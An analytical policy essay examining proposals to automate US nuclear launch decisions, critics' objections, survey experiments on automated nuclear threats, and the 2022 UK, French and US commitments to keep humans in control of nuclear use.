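Five years after the first article, the two men gave a clearer answer in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After each election, the new president would go through possible attacks with his advisers and choose a response to each. The system would run in one of two modes. In manual mode, software would process warnings faster and show the president the option closest to his earlier choice, but he would still give the order. In automatic mode, the system would match the attack to his earlier choice and authorise the launch itself. A president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary. The Soviet proposal that Oleg Belyakov defended in 1985 was very similar.

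Only automatic mode would break a promise that humans authorise every launch. Lowther and McGiffin maintained that their system does not give AI decision-making authority, since the president has already chosen every response. But in automatic mode a machine would still have to judge whether the attack is real and which scenario it matches. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were mistakes about whether an attack was real.

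They cited an American precedent. Early B-52 bombers carried a device that would detonate their nuclear bombs if enemy defences incapacitated the crew and the aircraft fell below a set altitude. This is a weak precedent for automatic launch because people would already have sent the bomber to attack.

Their main safeguard was to have several algorithms of different designs perform each task, with a human stepping in if they disagreed. Suppose each of three algorithms would mistake one harmless event in a thousand for an attack. If their errors were independent, all three would make the same mistake once in a billion events. But algorithms trained on the same simulations would probably fail on the same unfamiliar event, so the real rate could be much closer to one in a thousand. The rule also returns the hardest cases to a human, who would have even less time to decide after waiting for the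 algorithms to disagree.

### False alarms, missing data and deception

Michael Horowitz gave two of the main replies within weeks of the 2019 article, in an interview quoted in *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019). He worried that automation bias would mean "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that the system would have no Petrov at all. Field described an experiment in which pilots said they would not trust an automated warning of an engine fire without other evidence. In the simulator they trusted it without any, and afterwards they told the researchers that there had been other evidence.

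Lowther replied that people also make mistakes, because of stress, bias and groupthink, and that critics were asking AI for a perfection they did not expect of humans. He argued that layers of protection had prevented nuclear miscalculations despite individual errors, and that any AI system would need such layers too. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks human judgement is reliable, but automatic mode removes the human layers at the last step. The software that replaces them would have to be extraordinarily accurate because real surprise attacks are so rare. If a real attack came once in a thousand years and the system raised a false alarm once a century, ten of every eleven automatic launches would be mistakes. Using automatic mode only in a crisis would improve those odds, since a real attack is more likely then, but the system would also face more misleading signals.

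Horowitz also objected that an early-warning algorithm would lack real attacks to train on. Lowther and McGiffin had largely conceded this, noting that a program had mastered Go by playing it repeatedly and that nuclear war offers no such practice. In their later article they answered that existing sensors collect plenty of data for training programs on narrow tasks, such as judging whether an infrared signal comes from an intercontinental missile. That is plausible for a single launch, because countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites. But such data doesn't help a program decide whether a group of launches is an attack, or which of the president's scenarios it resembles.

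In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), another reply in the same magazine, Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, worried mainly about deception. Go players can always see which stones are on the board, he pointed out, but a nuclear adversary would flood American sensors with misleading information before a crisis. Once conventional fighting began, it might also attack the satellites and networks that supply an automated launch system with data. A system that treated the loss of data as a sign of nuclear attack might launch in response to a conventional one, but if it ignored the loss, an enemy could blind it before striking.

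O'Brien acknowledged that humans would struggle with the same problem. He saw no sign that a computer would do better, and feared that it might do far worse. He supported using AI to help people sort intelligence, but not to decide whether to launch.

A person who is unsure whether an attack is real can wait, an option that an automatic system is designed to do without. How much these objections matter therefore depends on whether a president can safely wait.

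### Does the president need to hurry?

O'Brien denied that Russia's new weapons had changed the strategic balance. Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so leaders would have more time to respond. Poseidon, a nuclear underwater drone, might destroy a port but could not reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the home of Strategic Command. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could surprise Washington, but that had been true for decades. He thought Russia wanted the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

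Some sceptics of automation disagree with him about gliders. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that gliders leave less than ten minutes for a decision, because they can manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before being detected.

Both positions are partly right. American satellites should detect the heat of the rocket that carries a glider, much as they detect any other missile launch. But the glider then flies lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radars would detect it later, and nobody could be sure where it was going. The president would get an early warning, but it would take longer to confirm. Automation would save only the minutes that people spend between detecting an attack and sending the order. It would not provide that confirmation, and a computer could not respond to a stealthy cruise missile that no sensor had detected.

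Horowitz told Field that those minutes matter less to a country whose weapons will survive, because it can still retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin objected that a second strike means a first strike has already happened. This is true, but launching American missiles sooner would not stop the warheads already on their way. It would save the land-based missiles from being destroyed in their silos. The main case for speed is therefore that it might deter the attack, but submarines also do that, as long as an enemy believes someone will be able to order them to fire.

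The hardest case for the critics is an attack that leaves the submarines intact but kills everyone with launch authority. O'Brien listed several ways to prepare for it without a machine, including mobile command posts, spare communications and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. Submarines could also carry a letter of last resort, in which the leader tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. This is predelegation to a human, who might misjudge the situation or refuse to fire, but could at least consider whether the situation was the one the leader had in mind when writing the letter.

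James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, offered a way to relieve the pressure while the president is still alive. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), he proposed that a president who was unsure of a warning could order a response that would begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles. Winnefeld called this option "decide under attack".

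| Is the attack real? | The president launches at once | The president gives no order | The president gives a delayed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The United States retaliates | It may fail to retaliate if he is killed | It retaliates hours later, even if he has been killed |
| No | It starts a nuclear war by mistake | A close call | He cancels the order |

Winnefeld saw only one way for a delayed launch order to cause a mistaken war. The president would have to give the order on a false warning and then be unable to cancel it, because he was incapacitated with no successor available or because the whole command system had failed. Winnefeld considered this extremely unlikely in peacetime. It would be more likely during a conventional war, when the same attacks might damage communications and produce false warnings. But the president would at least have judged the actual warning, which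 he could not do if he had chosen his response years earlier.

A delayed order would not help in a six-minute attack, because the president would still have to live long enough to give it. To prepare for such an attack, a country would need to delegate launch authority in advance, to a person or a machine. The United States can delegate to people, and its submarines give those people time, so its case for using a machine is weak.

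John Shanahan, the head of the Pentagon's AI centre, also did not favour automating launch. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (September 2019) reported a speech in which he said that nobody was a stronger supporter of AI in the Defense Department, "but there is one area where I pause", meaning nuclear command and control. In 2025, after retiring, he still held that only human leaders should make launch decisions.

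The replies are less persuasive for other countries. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. This fits Horowitz and colleagues' 2019 argument that states have the most reason to automate when they doubt their forces or leaders would survive.

### A threat that nobody can withdraw

Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation to guarantee retaliation. A government might also want it to make other threats more believable. Suppose a leader threatens a nuclear strike over a limited issue, such as a neighbour's territory, against a country that can strike back. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the other side may not believe it. Handing the decision to a computer might make the threat believable because the leader could no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws away the steering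 wheel. The political scientist Dan Reiter observed that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026).

A little arithmetic shows why this might work and what could spoil it. Suppose the threatened country would gain G by defying the threat and lose L in a nuclear strike. It thinks the probability of a strike is q if it defies the threat, and f if it gives in, because the system might launch by mistake. Its expected payoffs are:

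defying the threat = (1 − q)G − qL

giving in = −fL

Giving in is better when q is greater than (G + fL) ÷ (G + L), where q is the chance of a strike if the country defies the threat, f is the chance of an accidental launch if it gives in, G is what it could gain by defiance, and L is what it would lose in a strike. If L is 99 times G and the system never makes mistakes, a chance of a strike just above 1 per cent is enough to make the country give in. Nuclear threats can therefore work even when they are hard to believe, and a small gain in credibility may be valuable. But if the country sees a 5 per cent chance of an accidental launch, the chance of a strike after defiance must be about 6 per cent. An unreliable system makes a worse threat because the country could be struck even if it gives in.

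The other side must also believe that the system is on. Software can have a hidden off switch, and a leader has reason to deny it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable with a demonstration, a public announcement or a private message. They also argue that the system might strengthen a threat even if others aren't sure it exists. Lowther and McGiffin's design has the same weakness, since a president who can switch to automatic mode can presumably switch back. Removing the switch would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a mistake much harder to stop.

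This argument is weaker for a threat to retaliate against an all-out attack, because few people doubt that a president would want to respond, only whether he could. Commitment matters most for threats that a sane leader would not want to carry out. This makes automation attractive to a government that has invaded a neighbour and wants to deter other countries from helping the neighbour.

### Testing the argument on British MPs

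No state is known to have used automated nuclear threats in this way, so Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Schwartz works at Carnegie Mellon University, and Horowitz had criticised the American proposal in 2019.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

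In the first study, one group read that Putin would make the final decision. The other read that a computer would make that decision instead, and that Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order to the military, and the second group also read that the automated system was on. The researchers then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and whether Britain should join NATO in crossing it.

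The second study dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, to see whether the effect depended on that stark contrast. The third used the milder wording with members of parliament (MPs). Because there were few MPs, each read both versions in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
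| Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher if automated | Higher if automated | About 39 per cent for both threats |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower if automated | Slightly lower, not statistically significant | About 9 points lower if automated |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No significant difference |

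In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. Automation made people more cautious, but between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make the public find Russia more threatening and to raise support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons. It did not significantly increase any of these, which suggests that automated threats have fewer drawbacks for the state that makes them.

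The results for MPs matter most for policy, and they fit the theory only in part. Automation is supposed to work by making a nuclear strike seem more likely. The MPs thought a strike about equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, yet fewer of them would defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology that they could not bargain with, or may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. The nine-point difference among 117 MPs is a net change of only ten or eleven people, so another sample could easily give a different figure.

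When Schwartz and Horowitz presented the study to a wider audience in August 2026, they described automated threats as both more credible and better at making respondents back down. The first public study found both effects, but the second clearly supported only the increase in credibility, and the study of MPs clearly supported only the increase in backing down.

The scenario also removes the biggest obstacle to the strategy, which is making the threat believable. Respondents knew from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on, while a real government would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing. The effect would probably be smaller if people doubted him, though Schwartz and Horowitz left that question to future research. An MP answering a survey about an imaginary war also faces none of the pressure that allies, voters and the fighting would create in a real one.

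Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accidental launch might also push the target to back down. By the arithmetic above, this would happen only if backing down persuaded Russia to switch the system off. Otherwise the danger of an accident would remain whatever NATO did, and might even give NATO a reason to attack the system.

Schwartz and Horowitz oppose building such systems but conclude that some leaders may be tempted to build them. The evidence supports a modest version of that claim. Automation gave the threat a small advantage in an experiment where the system's existence was certain, and a leader who is losing a confrontation may want even a small advantage.

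This incentive weakens the National Security Commission on AI's argument for mutual promises. The commission assumed that states would leave launch to humans if they were confident that their rivals were doing the same. But if a state can win a confrontation by automating launch, its rival's restraint makes automating more attractive, because only the rival can still back down. The state's choice then looks more like the prisoner's dilemma that the commission named, which a promise alone cannot solve.

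## What did the United Kingdom, France and the United States declare in 2022?

In 2022, the United Kingdom, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, without waiting for their rivals to do the same. The United Kingdom published its own promise in June, the three countries published a joint one in July, and the United States published its own in October. The joint and American promises go further than the National Security Commission on AI had recommended because they also cover the information a leader receives and the steps that carry out the order, though they do not ban AI from either.

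### The January statement and the invasion of Ukraine

On 3 January 2022, the leaders of the United Kingdom, France, the United States, Russia and China affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". These are the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The joint statement does not mention AI, automation or human control.

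The United Kingdom, France and the United States pledged to maintain and strengthen national measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. The pledge covers a launch caused by faulty software, which would be unintended, but not a deliberate choice to automate, since a government could claim that a launch it had programmed in advance was both authorised and intended.

Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Burroughs (2022), in *2022 NPT Review Conference*, recounts that President Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons if other states intervened. The US Defense Department later wrote that Russia's words and actions were inconsistent with the January statement. The invasion made it much harder to agree on another joint text with Russia, and that year's promises of human control came from the three Western states.

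### Three texts between June and October

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022, is mostly a plan for adopting AI "at pace and scale", with a short passage on nuclear deterrence. The ministry thought AI might encourage escalation at machine speed, but might also reduce miscalculation by giving leaders better information. It promised to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons "at all times", however it used AI in its strategic systems, and strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

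*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022) lists nine measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The joint working paper is dated 29 July, three days before a conference of the NPT's parties opened in New York. In the seventh measure, the three countries promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

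In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published on 27 October, the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The promise ends a paragraph on unintended escalation, in which the department also wrote that the United States could launch its forces during an attack but did not rely on doing so, and that the president would have time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios. Because the promise applies "in all cases", it should also hold when the president does not have time to deliberate.

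| | United Kingdom, 15 June | Joint paper, 29 July | United States, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state promises to keep | "Human political control" | "Human control and involvement" | A human "in the loop" |
| What this applies to | British nuclear weapons | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions |
| Which decisions | Not specified | All "sovereign decisions" on employment | The president's decisions to start and end employment |
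| Does the promise name AI? | Yes | No | No |

### Who was first?

The American review was published after the British and French statements, but Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, remembers a different order. He told ChinaTalk that the American sentence was a first among the five nuclear-weapon states and that the United Kingdom and France adopted versions of it "later that year".

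Either country could be described as first, because the Defense Department had sent Congress a classified version of the review in March. If that version already included the sentence, the United States had adopted the policy before Britain published its strategy, although the public did not see the sentence until October. Outsiders cannot check this without the classified text.

Some indirect evidence supports Vaddi's account. Chris McGuire, who was then at the White House, recalls proposing a statement of this kind in mid-2021. The joint paper and the American review also share the phrase "for all actions critical to informing and executing", which is too distinctive to be a coincidence. Probably one text borrowed it from the other, or both took it from a common draft, but the phrase alone does not show which came first. The British strategy, published in June, does not use it, so Vaddi's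 description of a British and French "version" fits the joint paper better. The United Kingdom was still the first of the three countries to declare its position publicly.

France made its commitment through the joint paper. The country had already published ethical principles for AI. The UK Ministry of Defence welcomed the French and American principles in a passage on military uses in its June strategy.

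In the joint paper, all three governments described human control as "long-standing policy" but cited no earlier document. For the United States, the phrase describes practice better than it describes the published rule that the National Security Commission on AI had quoted in 2021. That rule did not cover how information reached the president, but in practice American officers already judged whether warnings were valid, and missile crews turned the keys.

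### What the wording requires

The British promise is the vaguest. "Political" implies that government leaders must have control, and "at all times" covers peacetime as well as a crisis. But the UK Ministry of Defence did not specify which steps a person must take. A prime minister who decided to fire would arguably have political control even if software alone had assessed the warning and passed on the order.

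A prime minister can also exercise control long in advance, through the letters of last resort carried on British submarines. If a letter counts as political control "at all times", a government could argue that instructions left in a computer count too. The British wording therefore does not clearly rule out predelegation to a machine.

The joint paper requires both "control" and "involvement". A human on the loop watches an automatic system and has some control over it, but takes no part in its individual steps. On a strict reading, the paper rules out this arrangement for critical actions, although watching could also count as involvement. The American phrase, "in the loop", is stricter, at least in its usual meaning, because the system must wait for a person to act.

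"Executing" covers what happens after the decision. If the president's order went straight to the missiles without a crew having to act on it, the United States would break its promise. Computers could still encrypt the order and guide the missiles, as they do now, as long as people still performed the critical steps.

"Informing" covers what happens before the decision, when people and machines detect a possible attack, assess it and brief the leader. The commission had not asked for a promise about this stage, and it wanted AI to help with early warning. The 2022 wording allows that help but requires a person to take part. The existing American procedure, in which the commander of NORAD judges whether a warning is valid, appears to meet this requirement. Software that sent its own assessment straight to the president would not meet it if the assessment counted as a critical action.

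Neither text defines "critical", the word that determines which actions require human involvement. Satellites detect missile launches without human involvement, although that detection is critical to informing a president. The governments presumably meant something narrower, such as the judgement that an attack is real. But a government that wanted to automate a step could decide that the step was not critical.

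McGuire's own view is narrower than the published sentence. He told ChinaTalk that keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether would be "profoundly wrong", because AI will greatly improve early warning and detection, but that the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. This view is close to what the commission had proposed, and it is compatible with the word "informing" but is not a reason to include it.

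### A decision the texts take for granted

Neither the joint paper nor the American review explicitly states that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. The review refers to decisions "by the President", and the joint paper to "sovereign decisions", meaning those of a state. The commission was more direct and ruled out decisions by "an AI-enabled or autonomous system".

Even so, the American wording is harder to evade than the commission's. Under the commission's sentence, Lowther and McGiffin could defend their automatic mode by arguing that a human had made the decision, because the president had chosen the response in advance. That defence fails under the 2022 sentence, because the software would still be executing the president's decision with no person in the loop.

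Only the American text refers to decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, so terminating their use would mostly mean calling back bombers or cancelling further strikes. Requiring a person to make that decision protects the "always" half of the always/never requirement, since software alone should not be able to cancel a strike that the president has ordered. The requirement also limits the automated tripwires against escalation that the commission had suggested, because a tripwire that halted a nuclear strike by itself would conflict with the American promise.

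The phrase also leaves unclear what it requires after the first nuclear strike. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a human must make the initial decision, but that once nuclear weapons were in use, AI might make many others, "potentially even including employment decisions". Vaddi imagined a president approving a whole strike plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would attack their targets without his approval of each strike. He added that no American nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now. Both ideas could be consistent with the American sentence if "initiate" means starting a nuclear war. They are harder to reconcile with the joint paper, which the United States also signed and which covers all decisions "concerning nuclear weapons employment".

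### The three meanings of keeping AI out

The commission's proposal would only ban machines from authorising a launch, which is one of the three meanings of keeping AI out. The joint and American texts also cover carrying out the order and shaping what the leader knows, but their only limit on how AI shapes the leader's information is that people must take part.

| Text | Authorising use | Carrying out the order | Shaping the leader's information |
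|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2021 | Humans only, explicitly | Not covered | Not covered |
| United Kingdom, June 2022 | Humans only, by implication | Unclear | Not covered |
| Joint paper, July 2022 | Humans only, by implication | Human control and involvement in critical actions | AI allowed, with human control and involvement in critical actions |
| United States, October 2022 | The president, by implication | A human in the loop for critical actions | AI allowed, with a human in the loop for critical actions |

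This is closer to the request arms control experts made to the commission in November 2020 for human control over every decision involving nuclear weapons.

The joint paper never mentions AI. This makes its promise more durable, because it does not depend on anyone's definition of AI. The British promise mentions AI but has the same advantage, since the government must keep control regardless of any use of AI. The omission also makes the joint promise easier to overlook. It appears between a promise to keep nuclear weapons safe and secure and an offer to improve communication between governments, and a diplomat who had not followed the debate might not have realised that it was relevant to AI.

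### The review conference

The NPT's parties hold review conferences to assess how well states are keeping the treaty and to agree on further steps. France, the United Kingdom and the United States offered to work with other governments on risk-reduction measures that the August 2022 conference could endorse, and listed human control among them.

Wan reports in *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* that many states thought the growing attention to risk reduction distracted from the nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm. The three governments had tried to answer this objection by writing that risk reduction does not replace their disarmament obligations. But their promise of human control would not eliminate any warheads, so it offered little to states that mainly wanted disarmament.

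The NPT Review Conference's *Draft Report of Subsidiary Body 1* (2022), the first draft from its disarmament group, is dated 12 August. The nuclear-weapon states would have promised to avoid any actions involving "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities" that could increase nuclear risks. This was more ambitious than the joint paper in one respect, because it could have covered the use of AI to track an enemy's mobile missiles. The draft did not include human control, and neither did one from the main disarmament committee four days later, although that later draft welcomed the five leaders' January statement.

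By the end of the month, the language on technology was much weaker. The NPT Review Conference's final draft would have committed the nuclear-weapon states only to more dialogue, including on "the potential implications of emerging technologies". The draft's risk-reduction commitments did not include human control.

That draft did have counterparts to two similar measures from the joint paper, one on not aiming nuclear weapons at other states and one on giving leaders enough time to decide. The first was easy to accept, since all five nuclear-weapon states had reaffirmed it in January. But the January statement did not mention decision time, so prior agreement among the five cannot fully explain why the draft covered both. The drafting groups met in private, and the drafts do not show whether anyone proposed adding human control or whether Russia or China objected.

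The final draft left out other ideas besides human control. Burroughs, who works for a group of lawyers that campaigns against nuclear weapons, compared it with a draft from 22 August. The earlier draft had called on the nuclear-weapon states to adopt policies of no first use and committed them to a dialogue on a multilateral framework for arms control, but the final draft dropped both provisions. It also replaced a promise not to threaten nuclear use for coercion with a promise to refrain from "inflammatory rhetoric". The earlier provisions would have restricted what the nuclear-weapon states could do or threaten, whereas three of those states had offered the human control clause themselves.

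The conference adopted none of this. It worked by consensus, so Russia was able to block the whole document alone. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, Russia demanded changes to several paragraphs in the final hours, including some on Ukrainian control of nuclear facilities. Russian forces were occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine at the time.

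According to the NPT Review Conference's record of the closing meeting, the Russian delegate said that his government objected to only five paragraphs, which it considered political, and wanted to amend them, not delete them. He also denied that Russia was alone, saying that many other delegations disagreed with parts of the draft. Many were unhappy with it, including New Zealand, which expressed "deep disappointment" at how little it did for disarmament. But Burroughs notes that these governments had still been prepared to support the draft. This supports the account of the conference's president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, who attributed the failure to Russia.

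The previous review conference, in 2015, had also ended without agreement, mainly because of a dispute over a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Human control of nuclear weapons played no known part in either failure. The risk-reduction commitments in the final draft did not include the three governments' promise, so the conference would not have endorsed it even if Russia had not objected.

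## Why did the commitment meet so little resistance?

Governments fought over much of the text at the August 2022 review conference, but published accounts describe no such fight over the promise of human control. Burroughs records that China successfully opposed a call to stop producing material for nuclear weapons. France and the United States objected to a sentence on the legal duty to disarm. American allies opposed a clause on reporting what they had done to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their alliances, until the committee dropped it.

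The conference's final draft did not include the promise, so other delegations had little occasion to oppose it. It is less clear why officials, officers and contractors in the three countries did not oppose it either. More than one explanation may be true. Most of the evidence is indirect, because little is public about how officials drafted the promises.

### A promise that cost little

As far as the public knows, the commitment required nobody to stop doing anything. The National Security Commission on AI had presented human authorisation as existing policy, the three governments described human control as long-standing, and none of them is known to have cancelled a programme. If there had been a programme to automate launch, some of the contractors and officers who depended on it for funding or their careers would probably have defended it.

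The United States had also had decades to build an automated launch system. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that the country could have fed a war plan into a computer and let the computer carry it out: "We could have done that a while ago, really, without AI." Chris McGuire, his former colleague, argued in the same conversation that removing the human "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit". The United States trains its crews to obey a launch order, expects them to do so, and has planned for the death of its leaders. He thought the only drawback of keeping the decision with the president was "a very stressful few minutes".

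The governments described the promise as existing policy, but the documents don't show that this is why nobody resisted it. A secret programme could have existed. The American wording also went further than the rule the commission had quoted.

The promise was also neither legally binding nor verifiable, so a later president could drop it from the next review. This suited at least one senior officer's view of how to restrain military AI. In 2019 John Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said he did not use the term "arms control" for AI, which he considered largely a commercial technology. He was more interested in international rules and norms, at least as a starting point. Breaking Defense, which reported the speech, noted that policies and norms do not bind the United States as formal arms control does. Shanahan was not discussing the 2022 promise, so his remarks show only that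 he found this kind of restraint acceptable.

Governments sometimes refuse to make promises that are non-binding, unverifiable and consistent with what they have always done. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet China is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states with a declared policy of never using one first. The other four want to keep the option of first use, partly because they believe it deters attack. Few people in Washington, London or Paris are known to have thought the same about the option of automatic launch. A promise of this kind is therefore easy to make only when the government does not value the option it gives up.

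### The Pentagon's puzzlement

McGuire worked for the commission before he joined the White House. In March 2026 he told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 he had suggested the United States declare that it would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. He remembered the reaction at the Defense Department as "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He said the statement "slipped into the review" almost because department officials had "bigger fish to fry".

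Vaddi said nuclear specialists were debating how many more weapons the United States needed, dealing with new weapons programmes that were late or over budget, and worrying about Russia and China. Most did not see why AI would change much, and they asked why nuclear policy had to cover it for the first time.

This account comes from someone who took part, but it is one man's memory, almost five years later, of how colleagues received his own idea. Vaddi gave a somewhat different version, saying that the people who drafted the review and the leaders who approved it wanted it to include language about AI. Both men could be right if a few officials cared about the sentence and the rest saw no reason to object.

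Somebody seems to have thought carefully about the wording, because the published sentence covers what happens before and after the decision McGuire recalls wanting to protect, as well as the decision itself.

The reaction McGuire remembers is also weak evidence that officials weren't paying attention. An official who asks why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions has understood the proposal and thinks it unnecessary. That fits better with the view that the promise didn't require the department to give anything up. Inattention would be a better explanation if officials had a reason to object and missed it. They may have had one, because the department wanted to use AI in early warning and the word "informing" could restrict that. But nobody involved has said that officials overlooked the word.

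Inattention explains the British promise less well. The UK Ministry of Defence published it in a strategy devoted to AI, so anyone reviewing the document would have been looking for commitments about AI.

### What commanders said before 2023

Another possible reason is that leaders and commanders did not want to hand their authority to a machine. American officers had said publicly that people should stay in charge of nuclear weapons, but they mostly gave other reasons.

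When Shanahan was asked in 2019 about the proposal for an American "dead hand", he answered, "No. We do not." He called nuclear command and control "the ultimate human decision". He also said the technology was immature and thought it would need a lot of time for testing. His centre had no part in modernising the nuclear command system, so he was not giving up a project of his own.

As head of Strategic Command in the late 2010s, General John Hyten sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the requirements for the next generation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Soon afterwards, in Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3*, he said that AI could play an important part in the system, but that people had to be in place at critical points: "There can be no mistakes and somebody has to check." He said his first thought on receiving a missile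 alert was whether it was valid, and that this was why people worked at the radars and missile operations centres.

General Robin Rand was talking about aircraft when he said in 2016, "I like the man in the loop; the pilot, the woman in the loop". He wanted a crew aboard the B-21 bomber. A pilot helps to carry out an order to use nuclear weapons but does not authorise their use. Rand also did not speak for everyone, since the head of the office developing the bomber left open the possibility of flying it without a crew later.

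Shanahan and Hyten were worried about mistakes, and Rand expressed a preference but said little about why. None of the three said that he wanted to keep power for himself or for the president. American officers have no launch authority to lose, although automation could take over their work of checking warnings and passing on orders. Serving generals are also unlikely to tell a reporter that a machine should launch nuclear weapons, even if they think so.

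Still, the officers treated nuclear weapons as a special case. In 2019 Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's standard term had shifted from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", partly because fields such as cyber defence need responses too quickly to wait for a person. Hyten insisted on "in the loop" for nuclear operations, and the 2022 review also required it.

The desire to keep authority is a more plausible motive for presidents and prime ministers, who would be giving up the gravest decision they could face. Vaddi said the American system was designed to make the president take that decision as a person, drawing on his own experience and feelings. But a leader who fears being killed or disobeyed may want automation as a way to keep control. McGuire thinks the fear of disobedience explains Russia's system. The desire to keep authority is therefore a reason to oppose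 automation mainly for leaders who trust their subordinates and expect to live long enough to give an order.

### Room for AI in the rest of the system

The promise also left the armed forces free to use AI almost everywhere else in NC3. In 2022 the Defense Department published a strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link sensors, commanders and forces across the military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes its three pillars as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to "make sense", in which software analyses information so that commanders can decide faster. Integrating NC3 into this network is one of the strategy's five lines of effort. Companies such as Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton are developing products for the network.

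The department therefore promised a human in the loop in the same year that it planned to connect nuclear command to a network built around AI. The two policies are compatible because software can prepare information for a person who then acts on it. As a result, officers who wanted better software and companies that hoped to sell it had little reason to oppose the promise.

McGuire gave the most direct evidence that a broader promise would have met more resistance. He told ChinaTalk that there was "reasonable discomfort" in the Defense Department about drawing red lines beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, because automation will bring large military advantages.

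Later statements by officers are consistent with this. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton said the military must keep a human decision in the loop "to maximize the adoption of these capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He seems to have regarded human control partly as a way to make AI easier to adopt. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials hope to use AI to speed up decisions, deliver orders, process intelligence and manage maintenance. Because Cotton spoke two years after the review, his remarks cannot show why officials accepted the sentence in 2022.

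The main problem with this explanation is the review's wording. If officials accepted the promise because it left them free to use AI elsewhere, they should have objected to the word "informing", which extends human control to warning and intelligence. They may have been satisfied with the room the text still leaves for AI in those areas. This is an inference, since nobody has published an account of how the department read the sentence.

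### Appearing responsible beside Russia

The three governments presented human control as something responsible nuclear powers do, and listed it among "responsible practices" in their joint working paper. In a joint statement for the review conference, which the UK government published, their ministers recommended the paper as a description of responsible practices and called on Russia to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric and behavior". They explicitly contrasted Russia's behavior with the practices in the paper as a whole, not with human control in particular.

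Such language is common in debates on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In a primer, the British think tank BASIC (2024) examined how governments used "responsible" and related words at treaty meetings between 2000 and 2023. It found no shared understanding of the idea, but governments often used these words to claim or deny that a country was a responsible state. BASIC (2025) adds that governments often use such language to justify their own practices while criticising those of others.

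A promise about human control suited this purpose well because it did not draw attention to the three governments' own nuclear policies, as criticism of nuclear threats could. Burroughs thinks the conference's draft failed to condemn President Putin's threats partly because condemnation would have raised the question of why similar American and NATO practices were acceptable. Criticizing automated launch would not have raised that question unless the Western states were automating it too.

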